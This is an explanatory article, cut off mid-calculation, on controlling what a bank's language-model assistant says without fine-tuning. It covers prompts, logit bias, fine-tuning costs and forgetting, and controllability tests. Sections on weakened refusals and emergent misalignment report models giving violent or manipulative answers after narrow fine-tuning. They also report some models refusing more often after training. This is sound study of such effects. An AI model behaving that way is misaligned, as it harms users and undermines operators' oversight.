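# Fine-grained content control of language models without fine-tuning in domain-specific applications

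## What is content control, and where in a language model can it act?

Content control means making a language model include or avoid particular words, topics, claims, styles or sentiments in its output. A language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that continues whatever text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Most organisations that use a language model did not build it. A bank or a hospital, for example, takes a general-purpose model and uses it for a single job, where much of what the model could say is irrelevant and some of it may be unlawful.

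*Towards Neural Programming Interfaces* (Brown, Wingate and colleagues, 2020) defines content control as the ability to make a network use or avoid an exact word, phrase, topic, style or sentiment. Earlier work had mostly steered text towards a broad topic or style. In 2020 many voice assistants still ran on hand-written rules and stored replies, although neural networks already produced much better dialogue. Brown and colleagues attributed this to a lack of controls: a company could not make a network keep to a given phrase, tone or topic, so it could not predict what the network would say, and most organisations found that too risky for anything facing the public.

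Companies have since gone ahead anyway. The British digital bank Starling, for example, runs a conversational assistant for personal and business customers and added money-management tools to it in August 2026, as Faridi (2026) reported in *UK's Digital Bank Starling Launches AI Tools To Improve Financial Management*. Operators now have to manage the risk while customers are already using the assistants. For a regulated firm, what an assistant claims can matter more than how it phrases the claim.

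Researchers define "content control" differently. *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reserves the term for requirements with an exact form, such as compulsory keywords, banned terms, length and layout, and puts topic, style, sentiment and safety under "attribute control". The distinction is real, since a program can find a banned word, whereas deciding whether a paragraph sounds reassuring takes judgement. But organisations' rules tend to mix the two, so Brown and colleagues' wider sense is more useful for applications.

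### A bank's assistant with six rules

Suppose a British retail bank puts an assistant on its website. The bank's policy, meaning the written set of rules on what the assistant may, must and must not say, runs as follows:

1. Answer only about the bank's services.
2. Explain investments, but never recommend one.
3. Always give the ombudsman's details in a complaint.
4. Never name competitors.
5. Write for a general reader.
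6. File a structured record of each complaint.

The ban on naming competitors is the most literal of these. A program can search for a list of names supplied by the bank, but it may flag harmless uses, since Halifax is also a town in Yorkshire and "chase" is also a verb. In *Virgin Money chatbot tells off customer who typed word 'virgin'*, Hogg (2025) reported that in January 2025 a Virgin Money chatbot told a customer "Please don't use words like that" after he asked about merging two Virgin Money accounts, apparently because of the word "virgin". The bank said that more was involved than a single blocked word. The chatbot was also an older system, not a modern language model, so the episode illustrates the risk of crude language checks but doesn't show how well current models follow rules.

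The ombudsman rule requires words rather than forbidding them, and only when a customer complains. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between British consumers and financial firms, says in *How to settle complaints* that a firm's final response to a complaint should include the ombudsman's contact details, a link to its website and a copy of its leaflet, and should tell the customer about the six-month limit for taking the matter further. The regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), also requires firms to send written information about their complaints procedure when they acknowledge a complaint (*DISP 1.2 Consumer awareness rules*). The bank's rule is broader than the regulations because it covers every conversation that contains a complaint. A program can easily check that the details are present, but recognising a complaint is harder. For example, "I've been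 on hold for forty minutes and the fee is still there" contains no word that a simple search would look for.

Rule 1 sets the assistant's scope, the range of requests it is meant to answer. Because the rule depends on what the customer asks, it can be applied before the assistant writes anything. A request for a poem is plainly out of scope. A question about how much deposit a first-time buyer needs could be in or out of scope, so somebody at the bank has to decide whether it counts as mortgage business or general financial guidance.

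Whether a statement about investments counts as advice depends on its meaning. The FCA's *Advice or information* describes information as statements of fact or figures, while advice contains an element of opinion and amounts to recommending a course of action. "This fund fell 12 per cent last year" is information, while "This fund has fallen far enough to be worth a look" is advice, even though the two sentences share most of their words. The distinction is not obvious to people either. In one of the FCA's examples, a firm gives customers a list of products with descriptions of risk categories and leaves them to think about which category suits them. The FCA does not count this as a personal recommendation, because the firm does not present anything as suitable for the individual customer. It may still be regulated advice if the firm lacks the right authorisation, partly because the list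 involves value judgements about the products' relative merit.

Writing for a general reader is a matter of degree. The rule allows one technical term but not a paragraph full of them, and the bank may want plainer language for a worried customer than for an experienced one. The complaint record, finally, goes first to a computer system. The FCA's *DISP 1.9 Complaints record rule* requires firms to record each complaint and the steps taken to resolve it, and to keep most of these records for three years. If the assistant writes the record, every field has to be where the bank's software expects it.

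### Knowledge, harmlessness and format

People often use content control on problems that have another cause. An assistant that quotes last year's savings rate lacks knowledge, and the bank can fix that by supplying the current rate sheet. Even with the correct rate sheet, the assistant may still tell a customer which investment to buy, which is a control problem. Liang and colleagues treat controllability, which concerns how a model expresses information, as separate from its knowledge and reasoning. They even say that sentiment control does not require the model to put factual accuracy first. No bank could accept that as a complete standard, but the distinction helps with diagnosis, because a wrong rate and a forbidden recommendation need different fixes. Control also does little when the model lacks the underlying ability. The method of Brown and colleagues assumes that the model can already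 produce the desired text, if only rarely.

Content control is also easily confused with general harmlessness training. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and avoid abuse, and that training is broadly the same for every customer. Recommending an index fund or mentioning Barclays is not harmful in general, but the bank forbids both for its own reasons. The bank may also need content that general training may discourage, as when an assistant for fraud victims has to describe scams in some detail. Liang and colleagues group the removal of toxic language and compliance with the law under "safety control", but the FCA's worked example shows that an application has to separate them, because whether a firm may publish the same list of products can depend on its authorisation.

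Controlling the output format is an even narrower task. Software can check that a complaint record has a date, a product and a category in the right places, but a record that passes can still have the wrong category, such as "fees" for a case of fraud. Rule 6 therefore combines a format requirement with a content requirement, and a program can fully enforce only the format requirement.

### How a language model produces text

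A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It receives the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far and the customer's latest message as a single sequence of tokens. It converts these tokens into numbers and passes them through many layers of arithmetic. The model's weights are numbers, fixed by training, that determine what this arithmetic does, and they stay the same from one customer to the next. Its activations are the intermediate results, which it computes afresh for each text.

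At the end of this process the model assigns a score, or logit, to every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. This is the next-token distribution. The software picks one token from it, adds that token to the sequence and runs the model again, until the model produces a marker for the end of the text. The probability of a whole answer is thus a product of many small steps:

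P(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Liang and colleagues express control by adding a condition C to every factor, so each step becomes p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, C). For the bank, C would be the policy. The formula defines the goal but does not specify how to achieve it.

How the software picks each token also matters. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual methods. Greedy search always takes the most probable token, which tends to produce repetitive text. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, often after discarding the unlikely ones. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest group whose probabilities together reach a threshold p. The temperature setting flattens or sharpens the distribution, and higher values make the choice more random. Under sampling, the same question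 can receive different answers, so a rule that held in a hundred tests may fail with the next customer.

### Five places to intervene

Wang and colleagues identify three places where control can act while a model is running: the prompt, the activations and the choice of tokens. An operator can also change the weights beforehand or check the finished text afterwards. The options at each of these five places depend on the operator's access to the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) distinguishes levels of access. Black-box access lets a user send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds limited information about the model's internals, such as token probabilities or some activations, and white-box access covers everything, including the weights.

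| Place | What the operator does | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Writes instructions, examples or documents into the prompt | Text only |
| Activations | Changes the intermediate numbers as the model runs | The whole model, or a host that permits such changes |
| Next-token distribution | Removes or reweights possible tokens | Token probabilities, and a way to alter them |
| Finished text | Checks, rewrites or blocks the answer | Text only |
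| Weights | Trains the model further | The whole model, or a training service run by its owner |

The bank can write all six rules into the input in a few lines, and this works with any model that accepts instructions. But the instructions are only more text for the model to process. They make compliant answers more likely without making any answer impossible.

Checking the finished text needs no more access than that. A word search can catch a competitor's name, and a separate model that judges whether a text breaks the policy, called a guard model, can look for recommendations. Brown and colleagues wanted text from their system to go through a series of quality checks before use. Checking delays the answer, since the customer cannot safely see it until the check is complete.

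*Sketch-Guided Constrained Decoding for Boosting Blackbox Large Language Models without Logit Access* (2024) distinguishes read access to the next-token distribution (seeing the probabilities) from write access (changing them). The common tool for changing them is a logit bias. OpenRouter, which offers many companies' models through one interface, accepts a value between −100 and 100 for a chosen token and adds it to that token's logit before sampling. For example, if the assistant has written "With your savings, you" and the model gives "should" a probability of 0.30, a bias of −1 multiplies that token's share by about 0.37, and its probability falls to roughly 0.14 after the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. A bias of −100 in effect bans the token. The assistant could still give advice, because "you could do worse than our tracker fund" contains no "should". The underlying difficulty,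 as Brown and colleagues pointed out, is that it is hard to tell from a single token which longer word it belongs to, let alone which topic.

Many operators cannot even read the model's token probabilities. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) tested the model services on OpenRouter and found that 164 of the 710 that responded (23 per cent) returned token probabilities, for at most the 20 most likely tokens. Access has shrunk among the best-known closed models, as *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) documents for releases up to March 2026. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 returned the top 20 probabilities, GPT-5 returned none, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned five, but only in some configurations. Google withdrew the feature with Gemini 3.0 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude models have never had it. Providers can also restrict basic sampling settings. Claude Opus 5 rejects any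 request that changes the temperature, top-p or top-k from its default, according to Anthropic's *Migration guide*. A provider can still enforce some customer-supplied rules on its own servers, but it decides which kinds of rule are possible.

Activations are harder to access. Brown and colleagues used a small second network to adjust the activations of OpenAI's GPT-2 without changing its weights, which was possible because they could run GPT-2 themselves. A bank can do the same with a model whose weights it can download, but normally not with one it can reach only through a provider's interface.

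Fine-tuning, the further training that changes a model's weights for a particular purpose, does not always require direct access to the weights, because a provider can run the training itself without handing them over. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* lists fine-tuning under white-box access, while *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) puts fine-tuning on a customer's own data under grey-box access. Both classifications are reasonable. Customers who fine-tune through a provider depend on it continuing to offer the service. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page records that its self-serve fine-tuning closed to newcomers in May 2026 and will accept no new jobs from existing customers from 6 January 2027.

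## Why not fine-tune the model for each application?

Training is the only one of the five places to intervene that changes the model itself. Developers use further training to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and declines dangerous requests, so a bank could in principle train its six rules into the weights the same way. The training run itself is now cheap, and most of the expense is in the work around it. Training for a narrow purpose can also change other behaviour unintentionally.

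### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Fine-tuning usually starts with examples, each of which pairs a customer's message with the answer the bank wants. The software feeds both to the model. At each position in the answer, it reads off the probability that the model gave to the token that actually comes next. For a message x and a wanted answer y₁, …, yₙ, the training loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities:

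L = −(1/n) × Σ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

Suppose a wanted answer begins "With your savings, you can", and the model gives "can" a probability of 0.10 at that point. The token then contributes 2.30 to the sum. If training raises its probability to 0.50, the token contributes 0.69.

To lower the loss, the software works backwards through the layers and calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the loss. It then moves each weight a small step, scaled by a setting called the learning rate, in the direction that reduces the loss. It repeats this on batch after batch of examples, often going through the whole set several times. Because the probabilities add up to one, raising the probability of "can" lowers those of the alternatives, including "should", even though nobody has listed "should" as forbidden. But it doesn't lower any of them to zero. A bank that fine-tunes a model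 to avoid investment recommendations therefore gets one that makes them less often but could still make one to the next customer.

Full fine-tuning updates every weight in the model. The hardware has to hold the weights, the calculated change for each one and, with the usual methods, two running averages per weight. The bank then has a complete new model to store and run.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original weights alone. Each layer of a model multiplies its input x by large tables of weights, and LoRA adds a much smaller path beside a table W:

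output = Wx + (α/r) × B(Ax)

The table A shrinks the input to r numbers, and B expands the result to full size. The rank r limits how complex the added change can be, and α scales it. B starts as all zeros, so the model initially behaves exactly as before. Training then runs the same loop but changes only A and B, together called an "adapter". A table of 4,096 by 4,096 holds about 16.8 million weights, while a rank-32 adapter for it holds 262,144, or 1.6 per cent as many. After training, one copy of the base model can serve many customers, each with a separate adapter.

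### What the work costs

Some training services charge by the token. Suppose the bank assembles 20,000 example conversations of 500 tokens each, or 10 million tokens, and passes over them three times. It pays for 30 million tokens. The American company Thinking Machines sells LoRA training through a service called Tinker. At the rates on Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* page in November 2026, the run would cost:

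| Base model | Total weights | Training price per million tokens | Price of 30 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | $0.44 | $13.20 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 35 billion | $1.177 | $35.31 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 397 billion | $6.60 | $198.00 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | $32.00 | $960.00 |

Failed runs and test answers add to the cost, but even ten attempts on the 397-billion-weight model would cost under $2,000. The training examples are likely to cost more. If a compliance officer spends five minutes checking each of the 20,000 conversations, that alone takes 1,667 hours, roughly a year of one person's work. A smaller set would take less work but would cover fewer of the cases where the rules are hard to apply.

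Joel Hron, the technology chief of Thomson Reuters, described these costs to Ben Lorica, who summarised the conversation in *What I learned from companies training their own models* (2026). The company, which sells legal and tax software and runs the news agency, began with commercial models and fairly simple LoRA fine-tuning. The models got better at the targeted tasks but worse at others. The company then moved to a much larger programme, which produced a model called Thomson.

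In *Thomson*, the company's technical report, Chen, Parker and colleagues put the computing cost of the final three-week training run at under $450,000. They estimate that the whole development effort cost about $40 million, including staff, experts, outside suppliers and computing. The final run was about 1 per cent of that total. Computing as a whole took a larger share, because the $40 million also paid for the experiments that led to the final run. According to Lorica, the effort lasted about two years and had a core team of roughly 30 scientists and engineers.

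The $40 million covered more than the content control a bank would need. Thomson Reuters also used it to teach the model law, with a training mixture of 200 billion tokens, and to train it to use the company's research tools. Chen and colleagues say that most of the money went into research and infrastructure that the company can reuse. But the split in spending between the final run and the earlier work shows how misleading a quoted training price can be.

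Expert labour is hard to avoid even on a smaller project. *How we built Thomson* (Kardos-Nyheim, 2026) reports that senior lawyers worked full-time for months on scoring guides for difficult research questions. Qualified lawyers also spent thousands of hours choosing between pairs of answers, and they did not always agree. Kardos-Nyheim cites a separate legal benchmark on which three experts, scoring the same answers out of ten, differed by an average of nearly two points. The bank would face similar disagreements over its ban on recommendations. If one compliance officer accepts "this fund may suit cautious savers" and another rejects it, training on both judgements gives the model an inconsistent standard.

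After training, the bank has to test whether the model follows the new rules and whether it has become worse at anything else. The bank has to repeat this work when its policy changes. If it decides that its assistant may discuss pensions, an employee can change a written scope rule in minutes, but a model trained to decline pension questions needs new examples, another training run and another round of tests. The computing might cost another $198, and the people who do the work have to be available again.

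### When the base model disappears

The bank would also have to repeat the fine-tuning whenever it moves to a new base model, because an adapter fits only the weights it was trained with.

Customers who fine-tune models through a provider may not control how long they can keep doing so. OpenAI is withdrawing self-serve fine-tuning in stages. New customers lost access on 7 May 2026. On 2 July 2026, organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost the ability to create training jobs. The last active customers lose it on 6 January 2027.

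Existing fine-tuned models keep working until OpenAI shuts down their base model. OpenAI will shut down both GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, so a customer that fine-tunes GPT-4.1 at the last opportunity can expect little more than a week of ordinary service, but OpenAI says some developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown. This version of GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so even the earliest customers will have had it for only 21 months.

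A model's retirement is less of a risk if customers can download its weights. Thinking Machines has also retired many base models from its service, including a long list of Qwen and Llama models on 12 June 2026, but *Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026) explains that customers can export their adapters and run them elsewhere. A bank with its own copy of the base model can keep using it with the adapter for as long as it likes. However, the bank has to host the model itself or pay another company to do so, and it misses the improvements in newer models unless it trains again.

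### Forgetting

Fine-tuning a model can weaken abilities that the new examples do not cover. Researchers call this forgetting, although it often affects the model's behaviour more than its knowledge.

Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, measured how fine-tuning affected the general abilities of seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, the largest with 80 billion weights. They trained the models on mixtures of general and either legal or medical material, then compared each with its original on tests drawn from 28 benchmarks. Training on example answers did the most damage. In one controlled comparison, it reduced general abilities by an average of 12.66 per cent, while direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers with one marked as better, reduced them by 2.71 per cent.

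The damage varied widely by model family. After legal training on example answers, the Llama models scored 13.5 per cent lower on following instructions, 9.2 per cent on keeping to a required format and 16.6 per cent on consistency across a conversation. The Qwen models lost only 2.1 per cent on following instructions. The Gemma models' willingness to attempt tasks with incomplete information fell by 54.9 per cent, because they refused more often, and their answers became 39.3 per cent less wordy. Some organisations might like shorter answers, but nobody requested these changes, which is a problem for content control.

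Poorer instruction following would be a particular problem because the bank will still want to put some instructions in the prompt, such as how to handle a temporary system failure. Training the model on one rule could make it worse at following the others. Kardos-Nyheim cites a 2024 study by Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan, which found that specialised training harms instruction following most. The CapTrack results suggest that the effect depends heavily on the base model.

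How much a model forgets also depends on the effort put into preventing it. While training Thomson, Chen and colleagues mixed in material that exercised the older skills and monitored for losses throughout. Thomson scored 91.4 per cent on instruction following, against 85.6 for Qwen3.5-397B, the model they started from, but coding still fell from 43.9 to 39.9 per cent. They call coding the only domain with mild forgetting, though their results also show factuality falling from 76.2 to 73.7. They warn that forgetting in large models tends to be gradual and hard to detect, so an operator with a small test set could easily miss it.

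LoRA reduces the problem but does not remove it. Thede and colleagues found that lower-rank adapters preserved more of the model's general abilities but improved its legal performance less. Replacing the legal examples with general ones did not reliably help, which suggests that much of the drift came from the training itself rather than from legal material in particular.

### Weaker refusals

Fine-tuning a model on harmless data can make it less likely to refuse dangerous requests. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* describes earlier work (2025) in which fine-tuning on innocuous, general-purpose datasets removed part of a model's safety training. One of the studies it discusses found that examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats tended to do the most harm. The bank's training set might contain many lists, since complaint procedures and product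 comparisons are often written that way.

The size of the effect varies. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) cites a 2025 measurement by Rim and colleagues in which benign fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful responses by 6.51 per cent in standard dense models. In the CapTrack experiments, even the gentler preference training made some models less likely to refuse unsafe requests, with losses from 1.1 per cent for Qwen to 7.1 per cent for Llama.

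A model whose refusals have weakened may still recognise harmful requests but fail to act on that information. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a simple formula can still identify harmful requests from the model's internals.

One partial remedy, SafeLoRA, compares a model before and after its safety training to identify the part of the weights that this training changed. If an adapter's update departs too far from that part, SafeLoRA projects the update back onto it. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) notes that the method needs no extra training or data. But it needs the weights of both versions of the model, so most customers of closed models can't use it.

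### Broad misbehaviour from narrow data

Narrow fine-tuning can also make a model misbehave on unrelated tasks, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of insecure computer code, and the model sometimes gave violent or manipulative answers to questions unrelated to programming. Most of the effect disappeared when they trained on the same code presented as material for a security course. The model's general behaviour seemed to depend on what the examples implied about the writer's intentions as well as on the code itself.

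The best-known figure from that experiment, misaligned answers in 20 per cent of cases, comes from eight questions that the researchers selected because the answers were interesting. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that the rate was 6 per cent on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. That is still far too high for a public assistant.

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and tested 12 open models with at least 8 billion weights. They trained each model on secure and insecure code and counted only the difference in misbehavior between the two, so that ordinary damage from fine-tuning would not inflate the result. Two models misbehaved consistently in both runs, and both had over 200 billion weights. Three more did so in only one run.

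The misbehaviour usually appeared late, after the model had learned most of the coding task. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90 per cent of the coding performance. This requires saving the model at intervals and testing each saved version on unrelated questions. OpenAI's service did not let the researchers do this with GPT-4o, so they cut the learning rate to 3 per cent of its usual value, which removed about three-quarters of the misalignment. Early stopping was less dependable in medical training, where it prevented the spread of untruthfulness in 67 per cent of cases.

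A bank that fine-tunes a model on carefully checked answers about overdrafts seems unlikely to produce a malicious assistant. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight models on 13 datasets known to cause this problem and scored them on eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with proper answers, and these showed almost no effect. However, they ran each combination only once, and Schreiber and Goldstein's results show that a second run can come out differently.

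Fine-tuning on unchecked answers could cause the same broad misbehaviour. Researchers have induced it by training models on incorrect advice, which a bank's old chat logs may well contain. This makes the compliance officer's 1,667 hours more important.

Researchers still debate the mechanism. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* presents evidence that the original model already contains a pattern of activations associated with a badly behaved character, and that narrow training strengthens it. Blocking that pattern during fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7 per cent to zero. Adding it to a model that had never been fine-tuned produced misaligned answers in up to 45.4 per cent of cases.

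### When fine-tuning is worth it

Fine-tuning can still be useful, because it can change a model's content substantially. Thomson Reuters built its legal model, Thomson, on Snowdon, a version of Qwen3.5-397B that a joint laboratory with Imperial College London had trained towards different values. According to Chen and colleagues, that training raised the model's score on a test of political neutrality from 51.5 to 85.3 per cent, and further training raised it to 97.3 per cent in Thomson. Snowdon's score on adversarial safety tests fell from 95.9 to 78.8 per cent, but Thomson's recovered to 93.4 per cent.

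LoRA is also better than its early reputation. SiliconANGLE's *Thinking Machines makes its Tinker AI fine-tuning service generally available* (2025) says that models trained with LoRA often produce poorer output than fully trained ones. Thinking Machines' own research, *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), argues that the two methods match under certain conditions. In Huynh's summary, the adapters must cover all the layers and have enough capacity for the information in the training data. Hugging Face reproduced the result with about two-thirds of the computing. A set of examples for tone or scope should usually meet these conditions. Teaching a model a large new body of law probably would not, and Thomson Reuters updated all the weights for its final model. LoRA can still have side effects even when it matches full training on the target task, as the CapTrack results show.

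*Text-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) takes a more experimental approach that avoids a training run for each new task. It trains a second network to produce LoRA weights from a written description of the task. Training that network takes a lot of compute, but it can then generate an adapter in a single step. In principle, a bank could edit the description and get a new adapter straight away, which would avoid much of the work of repeated fine-tuning. The published tests cover standard tasks such as mathematics, coding and question answering, so they do not establish that an adapter made from "explain investments, but never recommend one" would make the model follow that instruction. The approach also requires access to the model's weights.

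The strongest commercial results come from applications that need knowledge the base model lacks. The software company C3 AI has its own programming language, which hardly appears in public training data. Delgoshaie, Vaddi and colleagues (2026), in *Why C3 AI Fine-Tunes Its Own Models*, tested several options on 97 coding tasks:

| Method | Tasks passed | Response time |
|---|---|---|
| Leading general models with a single search of the documentation | 11% | 1–2 seconds |
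| Leading general models with tools for exploring the platform | 60–61% | About 2 minutes |
| C3 AI's fine-tuned model with 27 billion weights | 74% | Under 1 second |

C3 AI designed both the test and the winning model, and a single search is a weak form of retrieval. Thomson Reuters, by contrast, improved its legal assistant, CoCounsel, by rebuilding the assistant's tools. Hron told Bronsdon (2026), in *Thomson 1*, that this raised its success on an internal test from about 25 to over 70 per cent, before the company trained its own model. Even so, the difference in speed at C3 AI matters, because a bank's customer will not wait two minutes for each reply.

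Fine-tuning therefore suits stable, high-volume work with clear examples of success, and many guard models are fine-tuned for this kind of work. It also works alongside other methods. Lorica reports that Thomson handles only 5 to 10 per cent of the model use inside CoCounsel, and that smaller models and commercial ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google handle the rest. The company still has to control what those models produce.

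Delgoshaie and colleagues also found that choosing a training algorithm mattered less than defining a correct answer. They used a language model to score answers against a written guide, and vague criteria made the scores too noisy to learn from. A bank training a model to "never recommend an investment" would have the same problem until it defined which sentences count as recommendations.

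## What would fine-grained control have to achieve, and how is it measured?

A bank that decides against fine-tuning can still intervene at the other four places. To choose between them, it needs to know the seven requirements for fine-grained control, all of which it can test.

| Requirement | Example from the bank's policy | What a test measures |
|---|---|---|
| The wanted output can be reached | The assistant can explain a fund without recommending it | Whether any permitted setting of the control produces such an answer |
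| It can be reached from any starting conversation | The ombudsman's details appear whether the complaint comes in the first message or the twentieth | The share of starting conversations from which the control works |
| The effect is calibrated | A setting for slightly plainer language makes the answer slightly plainer | The gap between the requested and the actual reading level |
| The control acts only when its condition holds | The ombudsman's details stay out of an answer about opening hours | Missed complaints and false alarms, counted separately |
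| Nothing else changes | A ban on competitors' names leaves answers just as accurate and polite | Other attributes of the text, with the control on and off |
| It resists users who push against it | A customer who asks ten times for a fund tip still does not get one | The failure rate under deliberate attempts |
| The bank can change it quickly and inspect it | Pensions come into scope on Monday, and the bank can see which rules applied to each answer | The time from decision to working change, and the quality of the records |

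For prohibitions, the first requirement is reversed, so the model must be unable to produce the forbidden content. The bank wants its model to be able to explain a fund plainly but not to recommend one, whatever the customer asks. Calibration matters only for rules of degree, such as writing for a general reader, and not for a ban on naming competitors, because an answer either names one or doesn't.

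The fourth requirement needs two figures, such as how often an assistant gives the ombudsman's details when a customer complains and how often it gives them when a customer only asks for the opening hours. An assistant could get a perfect score on the first by adding the details to every answer, or on the second by never adding them. Similarly, it could get a perfect score for turning away out-of-scope requests by refusing everything.

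Results also depend on how specific the instruction is. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) presents SteerEval, a benchmark that covers several domains of behaviour at three levels of specificity, so a poor score on detailed instructions is visible even when the score on broad ones is good. The bank's rule on investments is at the detailed end.

### Reachability and controllability

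Before engineers design a controller for an aircraft or a chemical plant, they can ask which states the system can reach. In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) ask the same question about generative models, and argue that most work on controlling these models simply assumes that the desired outputs are reachable.

They describe a conversation as a series of turns that starts from an opening x₀. At each turn the operator supplies an input u from a set of permitted inputs U, the model writes something, and a program converts the text into a value y, such as a formality score between 0 and 1. The reachable set contains every value that some series of inputs can produce after t turns:

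R(x₀, U, t) = {y : some u₀, …, uₜ₋₁ in U give yₜ = y}

This set is defined for a single opening x₀. The system is controllable on a set of values Y′ if, for some number of turns t, R(x₀, U, t) = Y′ for every opening x₀. For the plain-language rule, U might be the wordings the bank could put in the system prompt, and y the reading level of the answer. A reading level is reachable for a customer if at least one wording produces it. The assistant is controllable over a range of levels if the bank can reach every level in that range for every customer.

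Nobody can work out these sets from the weights of a large model, so Cheng and colleagues estimate them by sampling. They divide the range of values into N bins, draw m inputs at random and note which bins the outputs fall into. They ignore any bin that a random input hits with a probability below p. For each remaining bin, one sample misses with a probability of at most 1 − p, and all m samples miss with a probability of at most (1 − p)ᵐ. The chance of missing at least one of the N bins is therefore at most N(1 − p)ᵐ. Keeping that chance to δ or less requires:

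m ≥ max(N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p))

The N is there because m samples cannot fill more than m bins. Suppose the bank divides reading level into 10 bands, ignores any band with a probability below 0.05 and accepts a 5 per cent risk of missing any of the others. Then log(0.005) / log(0.95) = 103.3, which rounds up to 104 samples. When Cheng and colleagues checked the same case on a real model, about 40 samples were enough.

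The calculation works for any model because it assumes nothing about the model's internals. *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) presents such certificates as a complement to benchmark scores, which developers can game. Cheng and colleagues say that their guarantees apply only to the chosen inputs, openings and measuring program, so *Controllable AI* goes too far in saying that a certificate holds for any distribution of prompts. If a value never turns up, the sampled inputs rarely produce it, but a better-worded prompt might.

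Demanding success from every opening is too strict to be useful. As Amo Alonso and Pavone point out, a single hostile conversation can leave the set empty. Cheng and colleagues therefore define the α-controllable set, which contains the values that the operator can reach from at least a share 1 − α of openings. The number of openings to sample is:

k ≥ log(ε × δ′) / log(1 − α)

Here ε is the tolerated error in the estimated set, and δ′ is the risk of exceeding it. Each opening also needs more samples than before, because the risk of a mistake adds up across openings. With 10 bins and the settings from the paper's experiments (α = 0.1, ε = 0.05, p = 0.05 and 95 per cent confidence overall), the smallest test of one attribute uses about 61 openings with 203 samples each, or about 12,400 conversations.

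The procedure is stricter than the definition because it keeps only the values reached from every sampled opening. A value that the bank could reach from 95 per cent of openings would have about a 4 per cent chance of being reached from all 61 in the sample. A value that the procedure keeps is therefore probably controllable, but one that it rejects may still be reachable with most customers.

### Where control failed

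In their main experiment, Cheng and colleagues asked three small models, SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, to write a story with a given level of formality. After each attempt, the model received a fixed message with its score and the target score. Without examples in the prompt, none covered the full range of formality within five turns, and all three tended to write formal text. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered the full range by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B did not.

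Cheng and colleagues also measured the distance between the requested and the actual formality, because a model can cover the whole range without following requests. It could, for example, write formal text whenever the user wanted informal text, and the reverse. For Qwen3-4B with examples, the median distance was 0.09. Larger Qwen models covered more of the range, but without examples even the version with 14 billion weights missed by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for picking a level at random.

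Feedback did not always bring the model closer to the target. In one run, the researchers asked Qwen3-4B for a story that was 96.31 per cent formal, and it wrote one that scored 99.72. When told this was too formal, it wrote "Kindly proceed to the designated location at once." It then changed the last words twice and returned to the same sentence. All of these answers were still within the experiment's tolerance of 10 percentage points.

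Success on one task did not predict success on another. Gemma3-4B did well on formality but failed the controllability test for producing odd and even numbers, which Qwen3-4B passed perfectly. When asked for a sentence with a given average word length, Qwen3-4B covered 7 per cent of the range, against 18 per cent for SmolLM3-3B and 61 per cent for Gemma3-4B. Qwen3-4B often produced stock sentences, such as the one about the quick brown fox.

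SmolLM3-3B usually gave an odd or even number as requested, but it failed the controllability test because its results depended on how the conversation opened. A bank could easily miss this kind of failure, because an assistant that follows a rule 98 per cent of the time on average might still break it whenever a customer starts with an angry message.

These models are far weaker than the best ones now available, so we can't infer much about a current assistant from their failure rates. But the tasks were also much simpler than following the bank's rules, and a program could score all of them.

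### Calibration and side effects

These experiments controlled one attribute at a time, so they could not show whether a change in formality had altered something else. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, address this by treating each text as a point in a space with one dimension per attribute. The original text is at z₀, the user wants it at z*, and the model's version lands at ẑ. The steering error is the straight-line distance from ẑ to z*. Chang and colleagues split it into two parts:

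miscalibration = error along the requested direction / length of the requested move

side effects = error at right angles to the requested direction / length of the actual move

Suppose the bank has a letter about overdrafts that scores 0.9 for reading difficulty and 0.6 for formality. The bank wants to lower the difficulty to 0.4 and keep the formality at 0.6. The model's version scores 0.5 for difficulty and 0.3 for formality.

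- The requested move is 0.5, all of it in difficulty.
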